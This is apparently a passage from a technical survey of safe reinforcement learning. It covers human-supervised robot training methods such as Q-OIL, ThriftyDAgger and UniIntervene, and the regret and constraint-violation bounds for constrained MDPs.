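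A trade-off curve for real hardware would show how the rate of safety events changes with the number of steps needed to reach a given success rate. HiL-ResRL provides two conditions, with and without a person, but a curve needs several levels of caution on the same robot and task. Researchers could vary the size of the residual, the force limit or how early the operator steps in. In GAINS, they could vary the share of predicted returns that the method averages. In simulation, very cautious and very optimistic settings both made learning less efficient, so the best value was in between. Nobody has yet measured the corresponding curve for violations on a real arm.

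Such an experiment would also need repeated runs. If emergency stops occur independently, 2 stops in an hour are compatible with a true rate of about 0.2 to 7 per hour. Fifteen stops in an hour are compatible with 8 to 25, so the difference in HiL-ResRL is probably real, but a comparison between two supervised methods would be much less certain. Running each setting for five hours would narrow the range to roughly 1 to 4 for a setting that averaged 2 stops an hour. Testing five settings this way would take 25 hours of robot time, with an operator present throughout.

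Serious damage is too rare to measure this way, but near misses are more common. A controller like SERL's already calculates both the policy's original target and the limited target it sends to the arm. Researchers could record the difference during contact to count how often the original target would have made the arm press too hard, even when nothing broke.

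## How much human attention does supervised training need, and can software share the work?

A person who controls a robot for 30% of a session may still have to watch it the whole time. Most current software that shares the supervisor's work reduces the time spent controlling the robot but not the time spent watching it.

### An hour of supervision in minutes

In a one-hour session with ten decisions a second and an intervention rate of 30%, a person would supply the action in 10,800 of the 36,000 steps, or 18 minutes, and spend the other 42 minutes watching, ready to take over. Cutting the intervention rate to 1% would save more than 17 minutes of control, but the person would still have to be there for the full hour.

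Switching between watching and controlling also takes effort. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define the burden on a supervisor as

$$B = C \times (L + I)$$

where C is the number of takeovers, I is the average number of steps in each, and L is the number of steps lost in switching to human control and back. The table divides up the hour for two styles of supervision, assuming that each takeover costs two seconds of switching.

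| Style | Controlling | Switching | Only watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 takeovers of 5.4 seconds | 18 min | 6.7 min | 35.3 min |
| 20 takeovers of 54 seconds | 18 min | 0.7 min | 41.3 min |

Both styles have an intervention rate of 30%. The second involves much less switching, but it may teach the agent less, as it did with HACO.

The formula leaves out the last column, which is reasonable if the robot calls for help by itself and the person can do something else in the meantime. If the person has to watch for trouble, the whole hour counts as human attention.

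### People step in when the robot stalls

Many training methods treat an intervention as evidence that the robot did something dangerous or wrong. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, November 2026) tested this assumption with eight people who were used to controlling robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The sessions produced about 200,000 steps, some 40,000 of them under human control.

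The researchers had trained a separate, highly capable policy for each task and used its value function to score every action. The robot's individual actions scored about as well just before a person took over as they did the rest of the time. People tended to step in when the robot had not been making progress, meaning that the estimated value had stayed flat or fallen for a while.

In held-out data, a simple model that predicts an intervention whenever progress stalls identified 61% of the steps where people intervened. A model based on the quality of the latest action identified 45%. However, only 17.5% of the stall model's predictions were correct, so people let many stalls pass. They also intervened for other reasons.

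The corrections were often poor. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of them. To measure how much worse than ideal an action was, Teegavarapu and colleagues used the ratio

$$\text{Subopt}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

where n(s, a) is the estimated number of steps to the goal after action a, and a* is the best action. The average was 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. If the best action would leave the robot 10 steps from the goal, a typical correction would leave it about 32 steps away. In 30% of takeovers, the robot was further from the goal at the end than at the start.

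Some of this gap may come from comparing people with a reference policy. A person who picks up an object from the left can score badly if the policy picks it up from the right, even if both approaches work. The researchers also influenced the timing by telling participants to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress. Nothing in the simulator could break, so supervisors of a real car might well react more to danger.

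Even so, the results are a problem for methods that treat an intervention as a sign of danger. Suppose a robot hovers safely beside a socket for three seconds before inserting a plug, and the supervisor takes over out of impatience. A safety critic trained on this takeover may classify the area around the socket as dangerous and keep the robot away from its goal. PVP would label the person's action +1 and the robot's −1. With corrections like the ones in this study, the action labelled +1 would be no better than the one it replaced in 30% to 48% of those pairs.

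A falling intervention rate is weak evidence that a robot is becoming safer, since supervisors may be intervening less because it gets stuck less often. In HIRL, supervisors were told to block only catastrophic actions, which avoided much of this confusion. In other systems, separate buttons for "dangerous" and "stuck" would distinguish the two kinds of intervention.

Q-OIL, which the researchers built on these findings, treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. It adds a small bonus to the reward for each step under human control. With an ordinary value function, this would teach the robot to provoke takeovers. With a bonus of 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.97, a 50-step takeover would be worth about 2.6, compared with 1 for completing the task. Q-OIL therefore learns a second value function without bonuses and uses it to value everything after the current step, so the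 bonus doesn't raise the estimated value of the mistake that led to the takeover.

On a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. Takeovers during training fell from 36 to 17, but the share of steps under human control fell only from 25.2% to 18.1%, because each takeover lasted longer. The experiments measured success and human effort but did not measure damage.

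The study also raises doubts about experiments that simulate the supervisor. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods under real supervisors and under three simulated ones. Only the simulated supervisor that reacted to stalls produced the same ranking as the real supervisors. A simulated supervisor that judged single actions, as in RLIF's simulations, favoured different methods.

### Fatigue and missed hazards

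How tiring an agent is to watch depends partly on how it moves. Peng and colleagues asked five students to train driving agents with four methods and rate how relaxed they felt, with 5 as the most relaxed. PVP scored 4.7 and HACO 2.3, a difference the researchers attribute largely to PVP's smoother driving. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the methods differ in many other ways and the questionnaire listed an oscillating path as a possible cause of tiredness.

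Jitter also seems to create more work. When the researchers put random variation back into PVP in the CARLA simulator, the person had to drive for 12,300 steps instead of 6,600.

Sessions in these experiments lasted at most an hour, followed by at least three hours of rest. Under that rule, four people would have to take turns to keep one car training around the clock. The limit was a precaution in the study's ethics protocol, so it doesn't show how long people can stay alert.

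The questionnaire measured how people felt but not how many hazards they missed, and a small increase in misses can matter a great deal. If an agent attempts 20 dangerous actions per 1,000 steps, a supervisor who misses 5% of them lets 1 through, and a tired supervisor who misses 10% lets 2 through. The violation rate doubles, but the number of blocked actions falls only from 19 to 18. If researchers counted only interventions, the tired supervisor's agent would appear slightly safer.

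Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a supervisor who is available and attentive throughout training. Reaction time also varies, as it did for the operators in the GAINS study.

### Who decides when control changes hands?

In HG-DAgger, the human driver decides when to take control and keeps it without interruption for as long as they want. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) designed the method to fix a problem with DAgger, an older method that chooses at random between the human's action and the agent's at every step. A driver whose steering only sometimes reaches the wheels experiences something like a delay and may overcorrect. A driver using HG-DAgger can also react to dangers that the agent's sensors do not register.

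Kelly and colleagues trained cars to weave between parked vehicles. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, with fewer collisions and road departures per metre in tests. The team also trained a real car among simulated obstacles. One person supervised the policy using a second steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver monitored the car itself, so each hour of training took two hours of human attention. Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger.

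ThriftyDAgger has the robot decide, so that the person doesn't have to watch. It calls for help if a situation is too novel or too risky. To estimate novelty, it trains several copies of the policy on different samples of the human's data and measures how much their actions disagree. It defines risk as

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q_G(s,a)$$

where Q_G is the discounted probability of reaching the goal. Risk here means the chance of not completing the task, and it also rises with distance. With a discount of 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a risk of 0.63.

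The supervisor sets a budget for how often the robot may call for help. With a budget of 1% and 10,000 past states, the software sets the novelty threshold so that 100 of those states exceed it, and sets the risk threshold the same way. Between 100 and 200 states would trigger a call. The robot takes back control only when its proposed action is close to the human's and its risk is below the median, which makes human takeovers longer and less frequent.

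These thresholds depend on the person's availability rather than the amount of danger, so a robot that needed help in 5% of those states would still call for it in no more than 2%.

When a robot's calls for help are reliable, they can save a lot of human attention. Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Their method improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's performance on their own task by 58%, compared with the next best method. These figures measure productivity, and a robot that hit something but still completed its task would count as a success.

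The main weakness of robot-triggered help is that the robot doesn't call for help when it fails to recognise a danger. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a clean glass door that its cameras barely register. The image looks like an open corridor, so all the copies of the policy choose the same action, to drive on, and the estimated chance of reaching the goal is high. The robot hits the glass without alerting its supervisor, who is busy with something else. Peng and colleagues warn that people in a self-driving car would face significant risks during this kind of training.

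A call can also come too late, because a person who has been doing other work needs time to understand the scene. If that takes three seconds, a car at 20 metres per second covers 60 metres before the person acts.

### Software that makes the corrections

A newer group of systems automates the correction as well as the call. *UniIntervene* (June 2026) starts from the view that most human effort in robot training goes into rescuing robots that are getting nowhere, not robots that are about to cause damage. It estimates the robot's progress V on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds up the recent shortfall:

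$$R_t = (1 - V_t) \sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i \,\big(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\big)$$

ΔV is the change in V in one step, so the software requires a gain of at least 0.005 per step. If V has been stuck at 0.4 for eight steps, R is about 0.017. If V has been rising by 0.01 per step and is now 0.4, R is about −0.017. The software intervenes when its estimate of R reaches zero. It then finds a similar past situation in its memory, picks a better state that the robot later reached from there, and steers the robot towards it.

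The trigger responds to stalls, as the people in the Q-OIL study did. A robot that makes quick progress by forcing a plug into a socket would not set it off unless the software had learned that forcing leads to failure.

On five tasks with a real robot arm, UniIntervene reduced the share of human-controlled steps to 14.6%, from 34.3% with HIL-SERL. In an hour of training, human control would fall from about 21 minutes to 9. The person still has to watch for the whole hour, because the procedure relies on a human to flag unsafe situations. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but each rate comes from 100 test attempts, so chance could explain the difference. The paper's main figures, 57% fewer interventions and 8.6% higher success, are relative changes.

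Liu et al.'s AutoSERL system (July 2026) uses software instead of a person to correct the robot arm during training. A person demonstrates the task once. The software then compares the arm's position with a section of the demonstration that moves forward over time. If the arm is more than 2 centimetres away, the software guides it back, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm stays stuck near the object for 20 steps, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. In most of the experiments, the software stopped helping after the first successful attempt that had fewer than ten interventions.

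AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts on each of the six tasks. It took no longer than HIL-SERL on five of them, and on hanging up a spoon it needed 35 minutes instead of 70. These tests always started from the same position, which suits a method based on a single path. During training, people still judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

Liu et al. call the response to a stuck arm a "safety recovery mechanism", but they report no count of collisions or damage. They argue that guiding the arm towards the demonstration prevents collisions because the demonstrator kept clear of obstacles. But in one of their tests, guidance without the recovery mechanism did worse than no automatic help, apparently because it led the arm into positions close to failure.

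In *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), a scheduler chooses among the learning policy, a controller that returns the robot to a demonstrated path, and a task-specific program that plans movements from estimated object positions. The scheduler learns which option works best, with a small penalty for using help. It also regularly runs the policy without help for a period, since it might otherwise keep relying on the program even after the policy had improved. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training.

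The paper compares all four systems on five tasks. The last column converts the share of human-controlled steps to an hour of training.

| System | Success rate | Steps under human control | Human control per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 84% | 54.0% | 32 min |
| UniIntervene | 84% | 18.8% | 11 min |
| AutoSERL | 74% | 14.3% | 9 min |
| UniIntervene++ | 90% | 0.8% | 28 sec |

AutoSERL needed human control here because its single demonstration did not cover every kind of failure. For example, when the gripper closed without picking up the ring, AutoSERL continued along the path without it, whereas UniIntervene++ reopened the gripper and tried again.

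With UniIntervene++, a person or the software was correcting the robot in 56% of steps, about the same share as with HIL-SERL, but the software did nearly all of the correcting. Some of the human work moved to an earlier stage, because somebody has to write the program for each task. Without that program, success fell to zero on both tasks the researchers tested.

The person is still needed for safety and mostly steps in early in training, when the policy may enter unsafe states. Those 28 seconds could be needed at any time, so somebody has to stay present and alert, and long stretches with nothing to do may make that harder. The paper gives no count of unsafe events, so it is unclear how many the software prevented and how many it left to the person.

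The share of steps under human control also depends on the operator. The same research group trained HIL-SERL to wipe a whiteboard for the two papers, and the policy succeeded in 85% of tests both times, but the operator controlled 30.5% of steps in the first paper and 63.1% in the second. A reduction in human control measured with one operator may be much larger or smaller with another.

### An instructor tested for preventing harm

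An older system did measure harm during training, though only in simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) describes an automatic instructor that protects a student agent in several ways, much as a parent might use training wheels or a steadying hand to teach a child to ride a bicycle. The instructor learns from earlier students when to switch from one kind of protection to the next.

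Each kind of protection has a set of trigger states. When the student enters one, the instructor moves it to a safe state. The student gets a limited number of rescues so that it does not come to rely on them. Safe training is guaranteed only if every unsafe state is in the trigger set and no single action from outside the set can lead to an unsafe state. The instructor doesn't need to know how to do the task, but somebody has to choose the trigger states. If they overlook a danger, the instructor won't rescue the student from it, just as a robot using ThriftyDAgger won't call for help when it fails to recognise a danger.

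In one test, students learned to land a spacecraft on a pad surrounded by rugged ground that they could not sense. The instructor stepped in when the craft left a funnel-shaped region above the pad, or came down on the pad too fast or at too steep an angle. The results are averages over ten students.

| Protection during training | Failures in training | Success afterwards | Failures in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
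| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow funnel only | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel only | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow funnel, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

The instructor that switched funnels prevented nearly all the failures in training and reduced final success only slightly. Students given a single funnel were about as safe during training but learned less, because they saw too little of the environment or found it too hard to explore. So the order of the protections mainly affected learning. The finished policies were no safer than those of students trained without protection.

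The schedule also worked for students it had not been designed for. Students with noisy sensors failed about 3 times during training with the instructor and 1,652 times without it.

These rescues would be difficult to do on a real machine. The simulated instructor set the spacecraft's speed to zero and placed it in a safe position, but an instructor supervising a real craft would have to intervene early enough for the engines to slow it down.

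## Is there a proven price for staying safe while learning?

An experiment can show how often one agent crashed, but not whether a better algorithm would have crashed less. Theorems can answer that question for small, fully specified problems. They show that under some definitions of safety an algorithm can stay safe and still learn almost as fast, while under others any safe algorithm must learn more slowly. The result depends largely on how violations are counted and on what is known to be safe at the start.

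### Regret and sample complexity

Most of this theory concerns a CMDP with a finite number of states S and actions A. The agent trains for K episodes of H steps, and each step brings a reward and a cost between 0 and 1. Let V_r(π) and V_c(π) be the expected total reward and cost of an episode under policy π, and let d be the cost budget. If the agent uses policy π_k in episode k, its regret is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi_k)\big)$$

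where π* is the best policy within the budget. Reward that only an unsafe policy could earn therefore doesn't count as a loss.

If regret grows in proportion to K, the agent never gets closer to π*. If it grows like √K, four times as many episodes double the total regret, so the average loss per episode halves. Even without constraints, no algorithm's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than √K.

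Sample complexity concerns the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, define it as the number of samples an algorithm needs to return a policy π̂ that satisfies

$$P\Big(V_r(\hat\pi) \ge V_r(\pi^*) - \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; V_c(\hat\pi) \le d + \epsilon\Big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With several constraints, the cost condition must hold for each one. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints. For 100 states, 10 actions, 100-step episodes and δ = 0.05, going from one constraint to a hundred raises the bound by about a fifth. But the definition puts no limit on what happens while the agent collects the samples.

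### Safe episodes that cancel unsafe ones

There are two common ways to add up violations over training:

$$\text{weak} = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_c(\pi_k) - d\big)\Big)_+ \qquad \text{strong} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_c(\pi_k) - d\big)_+$$

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the budget is 25, and an agent runs 50 episodes at an expected cost of 45 and 50 at an expected cost of 5. Its weak violation is 0, because the second half cancels the first. Its strong violation is 50 × 20 = 1,000. A car that drives very carefully in the afternoon has still had its crashes in the morning, so a bound on weak violation is a much poorer guarantee. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches can do irreversible harm.

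Cancellation can distort regret too. An unsafe policy may earn more reward than π* in some episodes, and this negative regret offsets poor performance in others. Strong regret sums only the positive terms.

Even the strong measure averages over what might happen within an episode. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, count each step separately:

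$$C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(c(s_h^k) - \tau\big)_+$$

Here τ is a limit on the cost of a single state, and s is the state the agent reached at step h of episode k. If τ is 0.5, one step at a cost of 1 followed by nine at 0 gives a violation of 0.5, although the average cost is only 0.1.

### Zero violation from a known safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent can keep regret at order √K without ever running a policy that exceeds the budget. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ the user chooses.

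The agent must know a specific policy π₀ whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below the budget d, not just that such a policy exists. The main theorem also assumes that the agent knows c₀, but Liu and colleagues show how to drop that assumption. The agent can run π₀ repeatedly until it has a safe upper estimate of c₀, and the number of runs this takes grows as 1/(d − c₀)².

The OptPess-LP algorithm uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. It estimates both from experience, with an uncertainty that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits to each state and action. It adds a multiple of this uncertainty to the estimated reward, which encourages exploration, and another multiple to the estimated cost. With high probability, the true cost of every policy is then below its pessimistic estimate, so any policy whose pessimistic estimate is within the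 cost limit also has a true cost within the limit.

At first the estimates are so pessimistic that even π₀'s estimated cost is too high, so the agent runs only π₀. With a budget of 25 and c₀ at 15, it keeps running π₀ until the pessimistic estimate of π₀'s cost falls below 20, the midpoint of the two. From then on, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is at most 25.

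The harder part of the proof is the regret, because π* itself may look too expensive for a long time. Suppose π* has a pessimistic cost of 31 and π₀ has one of 19. An agent that flips a fair coin before each episode to choose between them has a pessimistic cost of 25, which is just affordable. This mixture earns less than π*, but the reward bonus is large enough to cover the difference, so the agent always has an affordable option that looks at least as good as π* really is. Its regret can then come only from errors in its estimates, and those shrink with experience. The result, apart from logarithms and a term that hardly grows with K, is

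$$\text{Regret}(K) \lesssim \frac{H^3}{d - c_0}\sqrt{S^3 A K}$$

The gap d − c₀ is in the denominator because a π₀ that barely meets the budget leaves little room to mix in other policies.

If the agent knows c₀ but not the policy that achieves it, a second algorithm still gets √K regret, with a total violation below a constant that doesn't depend on K. In episode k, it uses a budget tighter than the real one by a margin of order 1/√k. This is a weak guarantee in the sense above, since later margins offset early excesses. The constant can also be very large. For 10 states, 2 actions, 10-step episodes and a gap of 2, it is on the order of 5 million times the largest possible excess in one episode.

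*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extended the zero-violation result to agents with several conflicting goals, such as speed and energy use. The agent also needs a known policy strictly within every limit. Without one, it must first learn a safe policy, and it violates the limits by a constant amount while doing so.

### Violations that no algorithm can avoid

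Xiong and colleagues proved that an agent that starts with no safe policy and no list of safe actions can't have both low regret and negligible violation in every environment when violations are counted step by step.

The proof uses an environment like a branching corridor with n rooms at the end. The agent spends a third of each episode choosing a route and the rest in one room. Room 1 has a cost of exactly 0.5, which is the limit, and gives no reward. Every other room gives a reward of 1 per step. In one version of the environment, all of those other rooms have a cost of 0.5 + Δ, slightly over the limit. In each of the remaining versions, one of them has a cost of exactly 0.5. The agent sees only noisy readings of the cost.

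An agent that always stays in room 1 never breaks the limit, but in most versions it misses all the available reward. To find out whether a better room is safe, it has to go in. Telling 0.5 from 0.5 + Δ takes about 1/Δ² readings, and each reading in an unsafe room adds Δ to the violation. Testing one room therefore costs about 1/Δ, and testing all of them costs n/Δ. The worst case is a Δ so small that the tests take up all T steps of training, which gives Δ = √(n/T) and a total violation of about

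$$\frac{n}{\Delta} = \sqrt{nT}$$

With 100 rooms and a million steps, Δ is 0.01 and the violation is about 10,000. The theorem applies to any agent that keeps its regret per episode below H/24, about 4% of the maximum reward, in every version. An agent can avoid the violation only if its regret grows in proportion to K.

Limiting violations can in turn force regret. Xiong and colleagues built a second set of environments with one forbidden state that pays clearly more than anything else. An agent without constraints soon learns to go there, and its regret can be as low as T^(1/4), or about 32 after a million steps. An agent that has to keep its total violation to order √T must choose among safe options that are almost equally good. Its regret is at least of order √T, which is about 1,000. (These figures ignore constants and the dependence on S and H.)

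These lower bounds describe the worst case, in which dangerous and safe states are nearly indistinguishable. A collision is much easier to recognise. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some fixed gap, Xiong and colleagues' own algorithm has a total violation of order

$$\frac{S}{\text{gap}} + S^2 A H^2$$

which doesn't grow with the length of training. The algorithm assumes that every action is safe until experience shows otherwise. It then works backwards from known unsafe states to find the earlier states in which every action might lead to one, much like the "no-win" situations in Oh and colleagues' work. So the agent still has to have its first accidents, but it has a limited number of them.

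### Why the two results do not conflict

OptPess-LP's zero violation and √K regret are compatible with the corridor proof because the two results count violations differently. Suppose the limit is 0.5 per step, room 1 costs 0.4 and room 7 costs 0.6. A policy that chooses each room half the time has an average cost of 0.5 in the rooms. Liu and colleagues count no violation if the budget allows that average, whereas Xiong and colleagues add 0.1 to the violation for every step the agent spends in room 7.

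The starting conditions also differ. Knowing from the start that room 1 was safe wouldn't help an agent in the corridor, because room 1 is the same in every version of the building and the proof works even for an agent that knows this. In the construction, room 1 has a cost of exactly 0.5, so it isn't *strictly* safe. With a matching budget for the whole episode, d − c₀ would be zero for a policy that always chooses room 1, and the regret bound for OptPess-LP would be infinite. OptPess-LP needs a known policy whose cost is below the budget, and it uses the difference to try things that might be unsafe.

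### Samples for a safe final policy

The room below the budget also determines how much data it takes to guarantee that the final policy is safe. The safety slack, also called the Slater constant, is the distance between the budget and the expected cost of the safest possible policy:

$$\zeta = d - \min_\pi V_c(\pi)$$

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied an agent with a simulator that can start from any state and try any action. With a discount factor γ, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent needs

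$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2} \;\text{ samples if the final policy may exceed the budget by } \epsilon$$

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\zeta^2} \;\text{ samples if it may not exceed the budget at all}$$

The first number is the same as for a problem without constraints, so tolerating small violations makes safety almost free. The second is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2}$$

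At a discount of 0.9 and a slack of 0.5, the factor is 1/(0.01 × 0.25) = 400. A slack of 0.5 is small here, because the discounted total cost can be as high as 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If the slack were 10, the factor would be 1. Halving the slack always quadruples the factor. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can remove this factor.

Real robots can't start from arbitrary states. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (February 2026), Liu, Li and Yang obtained equivalent results for an agent that must learn from whole episodes. The agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes if small violations are acceptable and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if they aren't. The ratio is H²/ζ², which is again 400 for 10-step episodes (H = 10) and a slack of 0.5 (ζ = 0.5).

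Their proof shows where the factor comes from. To be sure of meeting the budget despite errors in its estimates, the agent aims for a slightly tighter one, d − Δ. Tightening the budget by Δ can cost up to HΔ/ζ in reward, because a problem with little slack has few other policies to turn to. To keep that loss below ε/2, the agent has to choose

$$\Delta = \frac{\zeta\,\epsilon}{2H}$$

With H = 10, ζ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the margin is 0.0025. The version that tolerates small violations has a margin of 0.05, which is 20 times as wide. Errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so the narrower margin needs 400 times as much data.

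For 10 states and 2 actions, the formulas give 2 million episodes if small violations are allowed and 800 million if no violations are allowed. If each 10-step episode took one second, training would take about 23 days in the first case and 25 years in the second. The constants missing from the formulas could change both figures a lot, but not how their ratio depends on slack.

"Zero violation" in this result applies only to the policy that the algorithm returns, and only on average. The algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it used in training and picks one at random for each new episode. If half of them have an expected cost of 30 and half have an expected cost of 20, the mixture exactly meets a budget of 25 but still runs an over-budget policy half the time.

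The guarantee is weaker still during training. Unlike OptPess-LP, which overestimates costs, the agent deliberately underestimates them to explore, so its early policies can go well over budget. Liu and colleagues bound only the weak violation, which lets episodes under budget offset episodes over it. The excesses add up to about √(SAH³K), while the margin subtracts KΔ, which eventually becomes larger. The bound can therefore hold even if a robot causes damage for weeks during training.

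### Margins that shrink with experience

Zuo, Wang and He wanted a bound on strong violation for an agent with no known safe policy. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, starts with a wide safety margin and narrows it as the agent learns. With a budget of 25, the target cost might be 17 at first and 24 much later.

Several earlier algorithms also used a margin, but only its total over training had to exceed the total error. That approach fails under strong violation, which doesn't let a surplus in one episode offset an excess in another. FlexDOME therefore shrinks the margin no faster than the errors in its estimates and policy updates, so that after an initial period the margin covers the error in each episode. It also adds two penalties that damp the swings in the constrained quantity typical of Lagrangian methods, since a swing could carry the agent across the margin.

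The table shows how the guarantees grow with the number of episodes. The figures for a million episodes again ignore constants, so they compare rates of growth, not amounts of reward or damage. Zuo and colleagues use two earlier algorithms, OMDPD and UOpt-RPGP, for comparison.

| Algorithm | Needs a known safe policy | Strong regret | After a million episodes | Strong violation | After a million episodes |
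|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Yes | √K | 1,000 | Zero | 0 |
| OMDPD | No | √K | 1,000 | √K | 1,000 |
| UOpt-RPGP | No | K^(6/7) | 139,000 | K^(6/7) | 139,000 |
| FlexDOME | No | K^(5/6) | 100,000 | Nearly constant | Nearly constant |

Liu and colleagues stated their result for OptPess-LP in terms of weak regret, which lets negative terms cancel positive ones. That makes no difference here, because if every policy is within budget, none can earn more reward than π*, so no term is negative.

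Compared with OMDPD, FlexDOME stops violations from growing but has much higher regret. Part of the difference may arise because FlexDOME's latest policy approaches the best one, whereas OMDPD's guarantee covers only an average over its policies. Nobody has shown that regret of K^(5/6) is necessary. FlexDOME also needs some prior knowledge, because it uses a value for the safety slack to set the range of its penalty weight.

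### Constraints that make learning easier

A constraint can also reduce the amount an agent has to learn. Suppose a delivery robot can cross an icy yard, where it may slip in several directions, or take a dry path around it. If the rules forbid the yard, the robot no longer has to learn the average reward for crossing it. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (October 2026), Zuo, Stradi and colleagues turned this idea into a regret bound.

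They consider the "safe subgraph", which contains only the actions that respect the limit and can't lead to a state without a safe way to continue. The variance in reward that comes from random transitions is then at most

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,D^2 B$$

where B is the largest number of random transitions on any safe path, and D is the largest difference in future reward between the possible results of one transition. With D = 4, a constraint that reduces B from 3 to 1 lowers this limit from 12 to 4.

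The regret of SVAE, the algorithm by Zuo and colleagues, has one part that depends on the variance among safe policies and another that depends on how hard it is to rule out unsafe actions. They proved that no algorithm can avoid either dependence. If safe policies have no randomness in their rewards, SVAE's regret grows only with powers of the logarithm of K, but in the worst case it still grows like √K. The agent doesn't need a known safe policy, but it commits violations while it learns which actions are unsafe.

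### A supervisor as the known safe policy

Li and colleagues suggest using a cautious rule-based driving program with strict speed limits as the safe policy that OptPess-LP requires. A human supervisor could also provide this policy if their violation rate when driving were strictly below the budget. In the PVP experiments, a person driving alone caused 1.3 violations per 1,000 steps. That person would qualify under a budget of 2, with a gap of 0.7, but not under a budget of 1.

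If the budget were zero collisions, no policy could stay below it, and the safety slack would be zero. OptPess-LP's guarantee and the strict sample bounds therefore don't cover an outright ban on collisions.

The theorems also leave out human labour. OptPess-LP begins by running π₀ for a number of episodes of the order of

$$\frac{H^4 S^3 A}{\min\big((d-c_0)^2,\; d-c_0\big)}$$

For 10 states, 2 actions, 10-step episodes and a gap of 2, this is 10 million episodes. At one second each, a person would need about 116 days without a break to drive them. The proof counts only the reward lost in this phase, which is close to zero if the person drives nearly as well as π*, however long the work takes. The number of episodes actually needed may be far smaller than this upper limit, but regret wouldn't measure it.

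After this phase, the theorem requires no supervision because the agent's own cost estimates keep it within budget. But real supervisors keep watching, and they sometimes react too late. EGPO's bound accounts for their errors but not for the time they spend supervising.

Plaut and colleagues' work on asking for help is an exception, because they count requests to the mentor separately. In their 2025 paper, they proved that an agent can keep both its regret and its number of requests growing more slowly than the number of steps, even when errors are permanent and nobody resets the environment. They measure regret against the mentor, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever do better. It also doesn't count the time a person spends waiting for the next request, and it assumes that the answer arrives before the agent has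 to act.

### Too many states to count

Nearly all these results concern agents that can list every state in a table. The vehicle in the H-DSAC experiments received 240 distance readings. Even if each reading could only be "near" or "far", there would be 2²⁴⁰ states, or about 10⁷², which is too many for a regret bound containing S³ to be useful.

Like the bounds, the algorithms fail. OptPess-LP becomes less pessimistic about a state only by revisiting it, and a robot with a camera would almost never return to exactly the same state. The algorithm's cost estimates would stay at their most pessimistic, and it would run the supervisor's policy forever. A neural network can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones, but then the proof needs a reliable limit on the network's error. Wendl and colleagues' guarantee for learned models assumes that such a limit is available.

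One way forward is to describe states by a limited number of features. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) does this for problems that are linear in known features, both when small constraint violations are allowed and when none are. These assumptions don't fit a neural controller, which is nonlinear and learns its features during training. The result also assumes a simulator that can sample from any state and action, so it doesn't apply directly to learning on a physical machine.

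Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and assume instead that what the agent learns in one state carries over to nearby ones. The price depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Their bound on regret after T steps grows as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

so halving the average regret per step takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps. With one dimension that is 16 times as many, and with ten it is about 4 million times. Sensor readings on a real road are far from independent, so the effective number of dimensions may be much smaller than the number of sensors, but nobody has measured it for the vehicles and robots in these experiments.
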